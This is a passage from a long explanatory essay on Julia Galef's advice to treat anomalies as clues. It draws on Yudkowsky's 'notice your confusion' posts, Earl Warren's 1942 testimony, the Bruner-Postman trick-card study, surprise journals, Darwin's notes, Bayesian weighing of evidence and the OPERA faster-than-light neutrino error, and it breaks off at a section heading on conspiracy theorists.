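# "Lean in to confusion": Julia Galef's advice to treat anomalies as clues

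## What Galef advises and where the advice comes from

"Lean in to confusion" is the title of the eleventh chapter of *The Scout Mindset*, a book about reasoning by the American writer and podcaster Julia Galef, published by Penguin Random House in April 2021. Galef advises readers to get curious about an unexpected event before they find a way to make it fit. In this report, a theory is anyone's picture of how something works, provided it leads them to expect certain things. A physicist's account of motion is a theory, and so is an employee's idea of how a difficult boss behaves. An anomaly is an observation that should be unlikely if the theory is right. Confusion is the sense that the observation and the theory don't fit together. Explaining away an anomaly means inventing a reason for it, after the fact, that leaves the theory unchanged.

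Galef came to the subject as a teacher. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), a podcast interview, she recalls assuming at first that people would reason better once they knew about cognitive biases and logical fallacies. After several years of trying, she concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, because people who knew the fallacies could use them to attack opponents and never check their own reasoning. In her book, soldier mindset is the motivation to defend what one already believes or wants to believe. Scout mindset is the motivation to see things as they are, as a scout must when drawing a map that others will rely on. Galef says that everyone has both and that which one prevails depends largely on the situation. People looking up the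 address of an appointment are scouts because they need the right answer and have no stake in what it is, but the same people are often soldiers about politics.

### The argument of the chapter

Chapter 11 (pages 151–167) is in the part of the book on changing one's mind. Chapter 10 is about how to revise a belief without seeing it as a humiliation. Chapter 11 is about the observations that should prompt a revision and why they often fail to do so.

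In The Last Word on Nothing's *Learning to Think Like a Scout*, an interview about the book, Galef says that people usually respond to a surprise by looking for a way to make sense of the new evidence while keeping their original beliefs. She doesn't treat this as stupidity, since time and mental energy are limited and nobody can question everything, but she thinks people take it too far. According to the chapter-by-chapter *Book Review* on The Motte, a discussion forum, she thinks people shrug off surprises to avoid the trouble of updating their beliefs. The harm is easy to miss because each excuse may be plausible on its own. But someone who has explained away an observation no longer counts it as a surprise, and so never sees how many surprises there have been.

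Galef advises instead leaving the anomaly unexplained for a while and treating it as a puzzle. She demonstrates with a picture that makes little sense at first. Melanie Brewer, in her review *The Scout Mindset*, interprets the lesson as being that the details that most contradict the viewer's current interpretation can reveal what the whole picture shows. Dismissing those details as noise would discard the most useful part of the image.

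Galef applies the same thought to other people, advising readers to ask why behaviour that seems senseless might be rational. The label "irrational" can be applied to any behaviour, so it ends the inquiry without explaining anything. A person who turns down a generous offer may know something about it that the bidder doesn't, may want something other than money, or may have blundered. Calling the person irrational assumes a blunder without checking the other two explanations. Galef's favourite bad example is Spock, the supposedly logical officer in *Star Trek*. According to Quillette's review *The Scout Mindset* (2021), she compared his predictions throughout the series with what then happened, and found that his deductions led him wrong more often than not. He never used that record to reassess his powers of deduction.

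A single observation can sometimes overturn a worldview, but Galef thinks the change usually happens more slowly, as puzzles accumulate until a different theory explains them better. She borrows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "paradigm shift" for this process. Her example is a woman who had joined a multi-level marketing company, a business whose members earn money by selling its products and recruiting more sellers. The woman began to notice that the promises and stories she had heard did not match what she saw. No single mismatch settled the matter, since even a sound business can have a disappointing month or an exaggerated success story. Together the mismatches led her to leave, but only because she had kept the earlier ones in mind.

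Galef's advice doesn't oblige anyone to drop a theory as soon as an anomaly appears. Sometimes the theory needs only a slight revision, and sometimes one just notes the anomaly alongside others. In response to the worry that scouts will get stuck in permanent analysis, she told The Last Word on Nothing that one can act on a best guess, treat it as "the provisional truth", and re-evaluate if new evidence comes up. She also limited her general claim for scout mindset after finding that she couldn't defend an early draft's claim that it was always better than soldier mindset. In the published version, she claims only that people would do better with somewhat more scout mindset than they have by default.

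The examples don't prove much. The reviewer on The Motte, who liked the book, thinks its biggest weakness is that Galef relies almost exclusively on anecdotes. One is about a castaway who survived by keeping a clear head, and the reviewer asks how many people did the same and drowned. The marketing story raises a similar question. Some people must have noticed mismatches in a perfectly good job, brooded on them and quit, but they don't appear in books about clear thinking. The story helps explain how the advice can work, but it can't show how often it does.

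### Earl Warren and the sabotage that had not happened

One of Galef's examples of explaining away comes from the Second World War. As she tells it in the interview, the governor of California was convinced that Japanese Americans were plotting sabotage. When someone pointed out that there was no evidence, he replied that this frightened him even more, because it showed how secret the plot must be.

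The man was Earl Warren, later chief justice of the United States, who spoke at a congressional hearing in San Francisco on 21 February 1942. In the published transcript, *National Defense Migration* (1942), he testifies as the state's attorney general. He became governor only in January 1943. The exchange also went differently. Warren brought up the missing sabotage himself; nobody confronted him with it. He regretted that many people took the quiet since the start of the war to mean that the enemy had planned nothing for California, and he called the quiet "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The committee's chairman supported this view, saying that saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now, wouldn't they?", and Warren replied, "Exactly."

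I think the correction makes the example more interesting. In the version in circulation, Warren defends his theory under pressure, but in the transcript he offers the defense unprompted to an audience that already agrees with him. He does something similar a few minutes later. He had asked roughly forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty, and all of them said no. He found this "almost unbelievable", given how readily German and Italian residents came forward. He did not mention that there might have been little to report.

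Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, analysed Warren's reasoning long before Galef's book, in an August 2007 blog post, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. He argues that a fifth column, meaning a hidden group working for the enemy from inside, might well lie low for a time, but quiet is more likely if there is no fifth column. An observation supports whichever hypothesis makes it more likely, so quiet is evidence against a fifth column. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts at even odds and puts the chance of quiet during the first eleven weeks of the war at 60 per cent with a fifth column and 95 per cent without one. Eleven quiet weeks should then lower the probability of a fifth column from 50 per cent to about 39. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is far from proof that none exists, but the quiet should have made Warren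 less confident that there was a fifth column, and it made him more confident.

A reader's comment under *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* supplies the core of a decent defence of Warren. The commenter distinguishes three hypotheses: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs acting alone, and a disciplined organisation waiting for orders. Quiet favours the third over the second. Warren had this in mind, since he told the chairman that sporadic sabotage would have put everyone on the alert and ruined the larger plan. If the three hypotheses start at 10, 45 and 45 per cent, and the chance of eleven quiet weeks under each is 100, 20 and 90 per cent respectively, the probability of a disciplined organisation rises from 45 to 68 per cent. So silence can make an organised plot more credible if the main alternative was scattered sabotage.

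But on the same figures the probability of "no saboteurs" also rises, from 10 to about 17 per cent, so the total probability of saboteurs of any kind falls from 90 to 83. The quiet could not have raised that total, because quiet is most likely when there are no saboteurs. Warren told the committee that anyone who assumed the enemy had no such plans was living in "a fool's paradise". He used the quiet to refine his theory but never counted it as evidence against it. This is the error Galef warns about, though it is narrower than her retelling suggests.

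### The chatroom and the chest pains

The older maxim behind this advice is "notice your confusion", and its best-known source is another post by Yudkowsky from 2007, *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. He bases the post on a small embarrassment of his own, which he warns he no longer remembers clearly.

Yudkowsky was in an online chatroom when a man asked for medical advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had sudden chest pains and had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky. He had read that homeless people in New York called ambulances to get somewhere warm, and that the crews had to take them to the emergency room every time because refusing could expose the ambulance company to a costly lawsuit, so he thought paramedics would surely not walk away from chest pains. He explained this away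 by recalling that his own doctor had often stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and had always been right. He had once gone in with chest pains that turned out to be muscular. So he told the chatroom that if the paramedics thought it was nothing, it must be nothing, though he says the fit "still felt a little forced". The man later reported that his friend had made the story up.

It bothers Yudkowsky that he had everything he needed. He knew how ambulance crews behave and had even felt the discrepancy, but he used his ingenuity to explain it away. He concludes that a rationalist's strength is "your ability to be more confused by fiction than by reality", and adds a companion maxim: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge."

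The second sentence is close to literally true. Suppose two people hear the story. The first expects paramedics to take nearly everyone who reports chest pains to hospital. The second can explain either outcome: if they take the patient, the law requires it, and if they leave him, they know their job. Nothing the crew does will surprise the second listener, but he can't predict what they will do or judge whether a report of what they did is true. Probabilities across all possible outcomes must add up to one, so expecting one outcome more means expecting others less, and someone who won't expect any outcome less has made no prediction. The first listener risks being wrong, but true reports will mostly fit what he knows and false ones will tend to conflict with it, which is all that "more confused by fiction than by reality" means. Yudkowsky had the first listener's knowledge but talked himself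 into reasoning like the second.

A reader commenting under the post fairly objected that people remember the times they ignored a bad feeling that proved right, and forget the many times such a feeling came to nothing. The objection doesn't affect the point about explanations that fit every outcome, which rests on arithmetic. But the advice to heed a "quiet strain in the back of your mind" depends on how often such unease is justified, which is an empirical question. The chatroom story illustrates the advice but, as a single case, doesn't test it.

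### What Galef took from Yudkowsky

Galef has acknowledged Yudkowsky's influence on *The Scout Mindset*. As a guest on Two Pages with MBS, a podcast on which authors read from a favourite book, she chose *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, a collection of his posts, and said that readers of her own book would recognise how it had set her on course. She had been struck by its attention to the motivational side of reasoning. She gives other sources for her book's central metaphor: the linguist George Lakoff, who wrote about how English speakers describe argument as war, and Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory.

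It is harder to establish whether chapter 11 draws on the confusion post in particular. The passage Galef read aloud is a different one, in which Yudkowsky says that a sound theory can "take a hit or two and still survive". He advises lowering one's confidence a little at each piece of contrary evidence and waiting for more. If it keeps coming, confidence will fall until there is nothing left to defend. This closely resembles Galef's account of accumulating anomalies and her insistence that a single one need not overturn a theory. For the other half of the chapter, the instruction to welcome the feeling of confusion, the podcast's only evidence of a link is a resemblance to the chatroom post. That post appears in a separate part of the published collection, under the heading "Noticing Confusion".

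Two mistakes in Galef's spoken version of the Warren story also suggest where she got it. She makes Warren governor and has a questioner point out the lack of sabotage. Both errors appear in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in the passage Yudkowsky quotes at the start of his post. Two people working separately from the transcript would be unlikely to make the same two mistakes, so Galef's version very probably goes back to Dawes, whether she read him directly or through Yudkowsky. The errors fit either route equally well. The route through Yudkowsky is plausible because she knew his writing well, and it would matter here because he repeats the maxim about fiction and reality almost word for word in the same post.

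Yudkowsky and Galef discuss different kinds of anomaly. Yudkowsky's was a false report, and his mistake was to bend a correct theory about ambulance crews to fit it. Galef's anomalies are mostly true. There had been no sabotage in California, and the marketing company's promises did not match what its recruit saw. In her cases the theory has to change, which is why she can tell readers to treat confusing observations "as clues to a new theory".

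Yudkowsky's own formula covers both. He wishes the faint sense of strain came as a neon sign reading "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong". Someone who remembers only Galef's half may build a new theory of emergency medicine on the word of a stranger's unreliable friend. Remembering only the chatroom gives people an excuse to disbelieve any unwelcome fact, which is soldier mindset again. The strain feels much the same in either case, so it doesn't show whether the model or the story is wrong. Asking the man in the chatroom how far he trusted his friend would have helped Yudkowsky tell.

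## Noticing an anomaly and writing it down

Yudkowsky at least felt that something was wrong with the story he heard in the chatroom, but people can also miss an anomaly without any such feeling. The best-known demonstration of this used playing cards.

### Black hearts and red spades

In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed each of 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards, one at a time. Between one and four of the five were trick cards they had painted in the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. They used a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a precisely timed instant, to show each card three times at 10 milliseconds and then three times at each longer duration, up to one second. After every showing, the students reported what they saw or thought they saw. A card counted as recognised once a student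 had named it correctly twice in a row.

On average, the students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds to recognise it, and a trick card for 114. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards even at a full second. All but one of the students reported a trick card as an ordinary one at least once, often with confidence. For example, they reported a red six of spades as the six of hearts or as an ordinary six of spades. Half of them saw the red trick cards as a compromise between red and black, such as purple, brown, "rusty black" or black under red light. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

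Some students said that something was wrong before they could say what. Six complained that the symbols looked reversed or upside down. They were right in a way, because hearts and spades point in opposite directions and these students were calling hearts spades or spades hearts. Four of the six later recognised the card, and two never did.

Students recognised wrongly coloured cards much faster once they knew such cards existed. A student whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, and seeing normal cards beforehand didn't help. After one trick card, the time needed for the next fell to 230 milliseconds, and after two or three it fell to 84. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a habit of looking for anomalies, though students who had learned to watch for wrong colours might still have missed a card with eleven pips.

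These figures don't fit the overall average of 114. No student saw more than four trick cards, and at these rates even a student who saw four would average about 190 milliseconds. Either Bruner and Postman averaged in different ways or one of the numbers is wrong, so the fourfold gap between normal and trick cards is best treated as rough. Their interpretation, that people resist seeing what they don't expect, is also disputed. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung wrote that their findings were inconsistent with resistance. People may instead need more time to make out an unfamiliar object.

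Galef blames motivation for most bad reasoning, but the students had no stake in hearts being red. They only wanted to name the cards correctly, and they still reported the cards they expected. People who want to see things as they are may also need a method for catching what they would otherwise miss.

### How an excuse removes the surprise

Surprise can alert people to an anomaly, but it is easily lost when an explanation is at hand. *Learning From Surprise* (Munnich and Ranney, 2019) reviews research showing that how surprised people are depends partly on whether they have an explanation ready, regardless of how likely they would have judged the event to be. In experiments by Foster and Keane, people found it more surprising to discover on the way home that their belt was missing than that their wallet was. A missing wallet has familiar causes. Giving people part of an explanation also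 made an event less surprising.

People looking for anomalies can miss them because surprise fades when an explanation comes to mind, even a false one. Someone who explains an event away within a second or two may never feel surprised by it, and will honestly report that nothing odd has happened lately.

### The procedure

An anomaly is easier to notice when the observer has stated an expectation beforehand. In one study that Munnich and Ranney describe, 79 per cent of a sample of Americans believed that road deaths had risen between 2005 and 2010, when the rate had fallen from 145 to 106 per million residents. People who wrote down an estimate before seeing the true figure were typically "very surprised" by it, while those who saw it straight away were only "slightly surprised". Trying to recover the expectation later works less well. Neuropsychologists who had been told a patient's diagnosis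 overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it. Asking them for a reason in favour of each possible diagnosis reduced the error but did not remove it.

*Advancing science by designing for surprise* (Evans, Petroff and King, 2026) makes the same complaint about research papers. A scientist who spots a strange pattern, invents a hypothesis to match and then presents the pattern as expected "erases surprise", because readers can't see that it was unexpected. The expectation also has to rule something out. "Between 200 and 250 people will sign up" can turn out to be wrong, but almost any result would fit "sign-ups should be decent".

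People often don't know what they expect until they ask themselves. The Center for Applied Rationality taught an exercise for this in its workshops, in which people imagine an event and notice their reaction. An engineer about to send off a prototype might picture the technician walking back from the testing lab with bad news. If the engineer instantly thinks the disk must have snapped, they already expected trouble with the disk but had left it out of the plan. The exercise depends on a quick, unreasoned reaction, so it works best in familiar situations. Nearly everyone can intuitively predict how a ball will bounce, but few people have reliable intuitions about orbits or the manners of a country they have never visited.

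The next step is to watch for signs of strain. These can be much fainter than surprise, like Yudkowsky's sense that his explanation "still felt a little forced" or the students' feeling that the pips were the wrong way up. *The Art Of Noticing* (2015), a blog post on training mental habits, recommends working out in advance what the earliest clue feels like, for instance "a fleeting twinge of surprise", and using that as the trigger. *Scaffolding for "Noticing Metacognition"* suggests practising on puzzle games, which reliably produce surprise and confusion, often in the same order.

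In 2013 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) illustrated the skill with a detective story. A storm has been blowing from the southwest all day. The detective climbs through an open window on the south side of a house and reads the papers on the desk beside it. When the rain picks up, she shuts the window to keep the papers dry, then realizes that they should have been soaked hours ago. Somebody must have opened the window recently. She steps aside just as a club comes down where her head had been. The detective discovers her expectation only when the dry papers violate it, whereas the imagined prototype brings out an expectation before the event. Noticing the anomaly looks easy in the story because its author planted one clue and made sure that it mattered. CFAR admitted that it is "hard to train well-calibrated confusion", meaning confusion that comes when something is wrong and stays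 away when nothing is.

The person then records the anomaly at once, noting what they expected, what happened and why the expectation was wrong. The reason can wait if none is apparent. Demanding one immediately invites an excuse, and struggling to find one may make the person doubt the result itself. Munnich and Ranney describe an experiment in which people had to give ten reasons why a particular side might have won a war. They found this hard, and then judged that side less likely to have won than people who had given no reasons did.

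Finally, one has to reread the record. Six entries in which the same person underestimated the same kind of job have fewer possible causes than a single late delivery. Deciding how much any one entry should count against a theory is a separate step, and it is easier once the entry exists.

### Galef's surprise journal

Years before her book, Galef promoted a simple version of this record, the "surprise journal", in the Slate article *Surprise!* (Galef, 2015). She quoted the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's observation that surprise reveals expectations people didn't know they had. Each journal entry records the moment of surprise, why it was surprising, and "what this tells me". *Towards a Culture Free of Fear, Embrace Surprise* (Miller, 2015) reproduces one of the article's examples, in which people who thought they were early for a flight were actually late because they had the time wrong.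 They concluded that people should check their information before planning ahead.

The format is good, but I don't think that entry would help much, because "Make sure the information is correct" applies to every plan. An entry recording where the wrong time came from, such as a misread ticket or someone's memory, would give its author something to check before the next flight.

Galef also claimed that the journal makes errors easier to admit. In an interview with the business magazine Fast Company, quoted in Idealist Careers' *The Surprise Journal*, she said that people avoid evidence against their beliefs because "it is stressful to admit it, even to yourself". Admitting an error can feel like confessing to stupidity, and calling it a surprise makes it less painful. Lifehacker's summary of the interview gives the example of Galef's own teaching ratings, which were lower than her colleagues'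 and suggested that she had been overconfident. Writing "I was surprised by my ratings" could be more bearable than writing "I teach worse than I thought".

The claim is plausible, but she supports it only with her own experience. The gentler word can also let the writer avoid admitting an error, since "I was surprised that the client complained" may just mean that the client was unreasonable. The second line of the journal guards against this if the writer uses it to name the belief that made a complaint seem unlikely.

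### Five weeks of counting

In early 2014 someone whose work involved seminars, papers and experimental data tried to train only the skill of noticing confusion. The method came from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients sometimes use a clicker to count a thought or habit and so become aware of it. The experimenter used a phone counter instead, and pressed it on noticing an unresolved conflict between two beliefs. Merely failing to understand something didn't count. The experimenter kept working hours roughly constant so that the amount of confusing material would stay roughly constant too.

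The total was 150 presses in 35 days, a little over four a day. The weekly average rose by the third week and stayed up. The experimenter first calculated that the probability of such a rise by chance was about 0.4 per cent. A reader pointed out that this calculation treated the first week's average as an exact baseline, although it came from only seven days and the count varied from day to day. A simulation that allowed for this variation gave a probability of about 8 per cent, and the experimenter accepted the correction.

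Even a solid increase would have been hard to interpret. The experimenter might have pressed the button more often because they were noticing more confusions, or only because they were getting better at remembering to press it. They also admitted that wanting an impressive result might have raised the counts. More interestingly, they reported that none of the counted confusions had turned out to be unimportant. Some were about everyday matters, such as a wrong baking time in a recipe, which they caught before the cookies burned. But the experimenter decided both what to count and what was important, and might never have counted a confusion that seemed trivial at the time.

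### A programmer's log

A software engineer who spent more time on debugging than on anything else began keeping a table with two columns. He used the left column for what he had done, what he had expected and what happened instead. The right column was for the eventual solution and why his expectation had been wrong.

In an invented example, a programmer writes in the left column, "Imported a file of 500 customers, expected 500 records, got 499." An hour later, the programmer writes in the right column, "The program skips the first line, because I assumed every file begins with a row of headings." That assumption may have caused other bugs too. If a similar note, such as "I assumed the file looked like the last one," appears the following week, the programmer knows what to check first.

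The real engineer remembered to use the table only twice, so he never got as far as finding patterns. The second time, he was about to start debugging but made himself fill in the left column first, and he saw his mistake as he wrote down what had actually happened. He acknowledged that this might have been a fluke. Still, writing the expectation next to the outcome forces a comparison that is easy to put off while trying random fixes.

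### Darwin's memoranda and the peacock's tail

Charles Darwin kept such a record. In his *Autobiography*, he describes a "golden rule" he had followed for many years: whenever he came across a fact, observation or thought that went against his general results, he made a note of it "without fail and at once". He had found that such facts were "far more apt to escape from the memory than favourable ones". Because of this habit, he wrote, critics of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) raised very few objections that he hadn't already noticed and tried to answer.

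The peacock's tail is the famous example of a fact that troubled Darwin. Natural selection should remove a structure that makes an animal easier to catch and doesn't help it survive. On 3 April 1860, Darwin complained in a letter to Asa Gray, an American botanist who had reviewed his book, that the sight of a single peacock feather "makes me sick!" His answer was sexual selection. If peahens prefer males with showier tails, those males can leave more offspring even if they die sooner.

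The dates suggest that the feather didn't lead Darwin to the theory. The *Origin* already contained a short section on sexual selection when it appeared, some months before he wrote the letter. The feather still bothered him even though he had the outline of an answer, and he didn't treat the subject fully until *The Descent of Man*, in 1871. The case shows him staying with a discomfort for years, but it doesn't show him following the golden rule, because neither the letter nor the autobiography mentions a memorandum about peacocks.

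His work on primroses is a better example of returning to an anomaly after explaining it away. In 1838 or 1839 he noticed that a species of flax had two forms of flower, and he put it down to "unmeaning variability". When he later examined primroses and cowslips, he found their two forms far too regular for that. He then supposed that the plants were evolving separate sexes and that the short female organs in one form were disappearing. If so, those flowers should have set little seed. But when he fertilised them with pollen from the other form, that cross produced more seed than any other, so his theory was "knocked on the head". Further experiments showed that the two forms, though each had both male and female organs, were related to each other almost as the two sexes are. He published the result in 1862, and thought nothing in his scientific life had given him more satisfaction.

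### How the habit fails

An empty journal is the most common failure and the easiest to mistake for success. Anyone who deals with people or machines for a month will have some expectations that turn out to be wrong, so a month without entries almost certainly means that the journal's owner wasn't looking for them. Organisations can similarly leave surprises out of their reports. Miller once advised a company whose senior executive was known to dislike surprises, so the managers kept them to a minimum in their progress presentation. The project was producing results anyway, and the executive took this as confirmation that his style was working.

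A journal can also become a list of grievances, in which every entry records that a colleague was careless or a supplier unreliable and none names something the writer believed. "I expected delivery in a week although the last three took two" names a belief, while "The supplier was late again" records only the supplier's error.

Expectations reconstructed after the result are hard to spot because the writer usually believes them. They tend to match what happened suspiciously well, or to be so vague that any outcome would have fit them. The only dependable protection is to write down the expectation, with a date, before the result is known. If that was impossible, the entry should say that the expectation comes from memory.

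### Whether it improves accuracy

Most of the support for the habit is anecdotal: Darwin's recollections, a programmer's two entries, one person's phone counter and Galef's own experience. In her Slate article, Galef also cites the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who found that more experienced scientists are more likely to investigate surprising results. That could mean that investigating surprises makes people good scientists, or that experience teaches people which surprises are worth investigating.

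The nearest thing to a trial is a classroom study by Munnich, Ranney and a colleague. Students estimated one statistic each night, such as the income of college graduates or the level of American oil imports, and explained their estimates to classmates the next day. Their estimates improved between tests before and after the course, even on subjects the course didn't cover, such as how long people sleep. A control class did not improve. But the study compared only two classes, and because the course combined estimating with a lot of discussion, it can't show which part helped. In another study, 95 eighth-graders estimated eight statistics over four days and then saw the true values. The more a figure surprised them, the better they remembered it eight days later, but after twelve weeks surprise no longer predicted what they remembered.

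These studies support stating an expectation first and paying attention to the result. They didn't test whether people who record anomalies later hold more accurate theories, and no published trial appears to have compared people who keep a surprise journal with people who don't.

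## Judging what an anomaly is worth

An entry in a surprise journal shows that an expectation failed, but not why. The theory behind the expectation may be wrong. The report may be wrong, because a witness lied, an instrument misread or someone misremembered. Or both may be right, and the result was due to chance. The choice among these explanations has to rest on something other than the feeling of confusion.

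### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Prior odds compare how probable two explanations were before the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The chatroom story can serve as an example, with hypothetical figures. Suppose that 5 per cent of such second-hand stories are invented, and that the odd detail, a crew leaving a man with chest pains at home, appears in 1 in 20 invented stories but only 1 in 1,000 true ones. The prior odds of invention are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 50, so the new odds are 50 to 19, a probability of about 72 per cent. Counting stories gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 stories, 5,000 are invented and 250 of those contain the detail, while 95,000 are true and 95 of those contain it. So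 250 of the 345 stories with the detail are invented, even though most invented stories don't have it.

The other two verdicts share the remaining 28 per cent. Yudkowsky may have been wrong about how ambulance crews behave, or he may have been right and this crew made a rare mistake.

Readers of *Your Strength as a Rationalist* argued about these quantities without putting numbers on them. One insisted that a stranger had no motive to lie and that having "read something somewhere" about ambulances was a poor reason to doubt him. The first point lowers the prior odds that the story was invented, and the second lowers the likelihood ratio. If only 1 per cent of the stories are made up, the probability of invention falls from 72 per cent to 34 per cent. If 5 per cent are made up but crews leave the patient in 1 in 100 true stories, the probability falls to 21 per cent. The two sides can use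 this arithmetic to see what they disagree about, but not to settle which figures are right.

The likeliest verdict also doesn't settle what to do. If it is 72 per cent likely, there is still more than a one-in-four chance that a man with worsening chest pains is sitting at home. Another reader suggested telling him to go to the emergency room anyway and keeping any doubts private, which is better advice than Yudkowsky gave.

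The calculation also covers only the explanations that someone has thought of. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky recalled a friend who saw bright floating shapes and then had a terrible headache. She drew the shapes as half-circles with their left sides missing. Yudkowsky, who had studied some neurology, feared a stroke and went with her to an emergency room, where nobody seemed alarmed. She was having a migraine. He had heard of migraines but didn't know their symptoms, so he hadn't considered the most common explanation.

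### Adding anomalies up

The recruit in Galef's marketing example had no single observation as telling as the ambulance crew's departure. Suppose a rival theory ("this business can't pay its members what it promises") starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and each mismatch is three times as probable if the rival is true as if it is false. The first mismatch raises the theory's probability to about 3 per cent, and the next four raise it to 8, 21, 45 and 71 per cent. Someone who explains away each mismatch and starts again from 1 per cent never gets above about 3 per cent.

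This works only if the five observations are independent, meaning that once you assume an explanation, learning of one observation doesn't change how likely the others are. If five disappointed sellers are all repeating one angry blog post, they count as a single observation, and the rival theory stays at 3 per cent.

An anomaly has to be weighed together with the observations that fit the theory. The passage by Yudkowsky that Galef read aloud on Two Pages with MBS uses the example of a coin that supposedly comes up heads 95 per cent of the time. Such a coin should land tails about once in 20 flips, so an occasional tail fits the theory. A hundred flips without a tail would itself be an anomaly, because it would happen only about six times in a thousand.

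Suppose the coin really is biased in this way, but someone suspects it is fair. Each tail is ten times as probable with a fair coin. After a hundred flips with five tails, someone who counted only the tails would calculate odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, and would be wrong. Each of the 95 heads is 1.9 times as probable with the biased coin, and together they far outweigh the tails. A surprise journal records only the surprises, which in this example are the tails. Its owner can use it to decide where to look, but can't work out the odds from it without some idea of how often the theory was right.

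### What people do with anomalies

People rarely calculate any of this. In *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) list seven things people do instead, only one of which is to give up the theory. Their experiment used the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinctions at the end of the Cretaceous period. The anomaly was evidence that the layer of clay marking the extinctions had built up over 10,000 years, when the theory suggests it should have taken months or a few years. A believer in the meteor could ignore the evidence, or reject it as error or fraud. They could say that the theory was never meant to cover clay, or that it will explain the clay some day. They could accept the evidence but reinterpret it, perhaps by supposing that rain washed the dust into place slowly, or they could alter a detail of the theory.

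None of these responses is always a mistake. Rejecting the evidence is correct if someone got the dating wrong. Putting it aside for later is closest to Galef's advice, but in Chinn and Brewer's version the person assumes that the old theory will eventually explain the evidence, while Galef leaves that open.

The experiment's results are discouraging. Some of the 64 undergraduates read that two scientists had examined the clay at one site. Others read that many scientists around the world had reached the same conclusion by two independent methods. The stronger evidence should have been much harder to dismiss, because both methods would have to be wrong. Yet on a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the evidence was 5.4 for the weak version and 5.6 for the strong one. Of the 16 students who rejected the strong evidence, seven attacked one method and ignored the other.

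*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed recordings of 12 meetings that the psychologist Kevin Dunbar had attended at three leading molecular biology laboratories. Of the 417 results the scientists discussed, 223 were not what they had predicted. They first blamed the method for 196 of these, suspecting, for example, the wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

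In interviews, the scientists attributed their caution to knowing how often experiments go wrong. That knowledge is a prior, though relying on it here looks like soldier mindset. They also followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 appeared again. They gave theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 and methodological ones for 33, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12 per cent to 61. Fugelsang and colleagues then gave 32 students a simpler task, judging from a series of patients whether a red pill caused happiness. The students also discounted data that clashed with the theory they had been given, but this bias had largely faded by the fortieth patient.

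The laboratory study records what the scientists said about their results and can't show whether they were right. Still, 70 of the 154 surprises they followed up did not recur, so their suspicion was often reasonable. The 69 surprises that nobody followed up are more worrying.

Repetition is a good way to catch chance results and one-off slips, but it works much less well for a fault in the method, which will produce the same wrong result every time.

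### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, seemed to have travelled about 20 parts per million faster than light, which is impossible under Einstein's theory of relativity. The neutrinos were sent from CERN, the European physics laboratory, to the OPERA detector 730 kilometres away, inside the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

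With more than 15,000 neutrinos in the sample, chance was a poor explanation. That left an error in relativity or an error in the timing. Relativity had survived many earlier tests. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) mentions one from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at far lower energies. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the prior probability of neutrinos really being this fast was one in a million, and that even after months of checks there was one chance in a thousand of a hidden fault that would imitate the effect. Both explanations predict the early arrival, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds remain a thousand to one in favour of a fault.

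So physicists could fail to find a fault and still reasonably believe there was one. The OPERA team made the result public without claiming that it disproved relativity. Their spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said the potential impact was "too large to draw immediate conclusions or attempt physics interpretations", and the team asked other physicists to look for the mistake.

In its first major check, the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, so that they could match each neutrino to the pulse that had produced it. About 20 neutrinos arrived early, just as before. This ruled out one source of error, but the team was still timing the neutrinos through the same faulty connection. In February 2012 the team reported that an oscillator could have made the neutrinos look too slow and that a fibre-optic connector could have made them look too fast. According to Scientific American's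 *Faster-than-light neutrinos explained?*, the cable was loose, and after researchers tightened it the data arrived 60 nanoseconds earlier than they had assumed.

ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing, reported in March that it had measured seven neutrinos, all travelling at speeds consistent with that of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's thousands because they did not depend on OPERA's clock. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, checked OPERA's timing without using neutrinos from CERN. They compared when 306 cosmic-ray particles passed through OPERA and through LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. They found that OPERA's timing had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds between August 2008 and December 2011, which covered the whole period of the neutrino measurement. After correcting for the faults,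 Adam and colleagues found a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds from the speed of light, well within the margin of error.

The early arrival was an artefact, a result produced by the measurement or reporting rather than by the thing studied. Anyone who had built new physics on it would have repeated Yudkowsky's chatroom mistake on a larger scale. But the anomaly was still worth pursuing, because doing so led the team to a fault that had been in their equipment for more than three years.

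### Conspiracy theorists collect anomalies too

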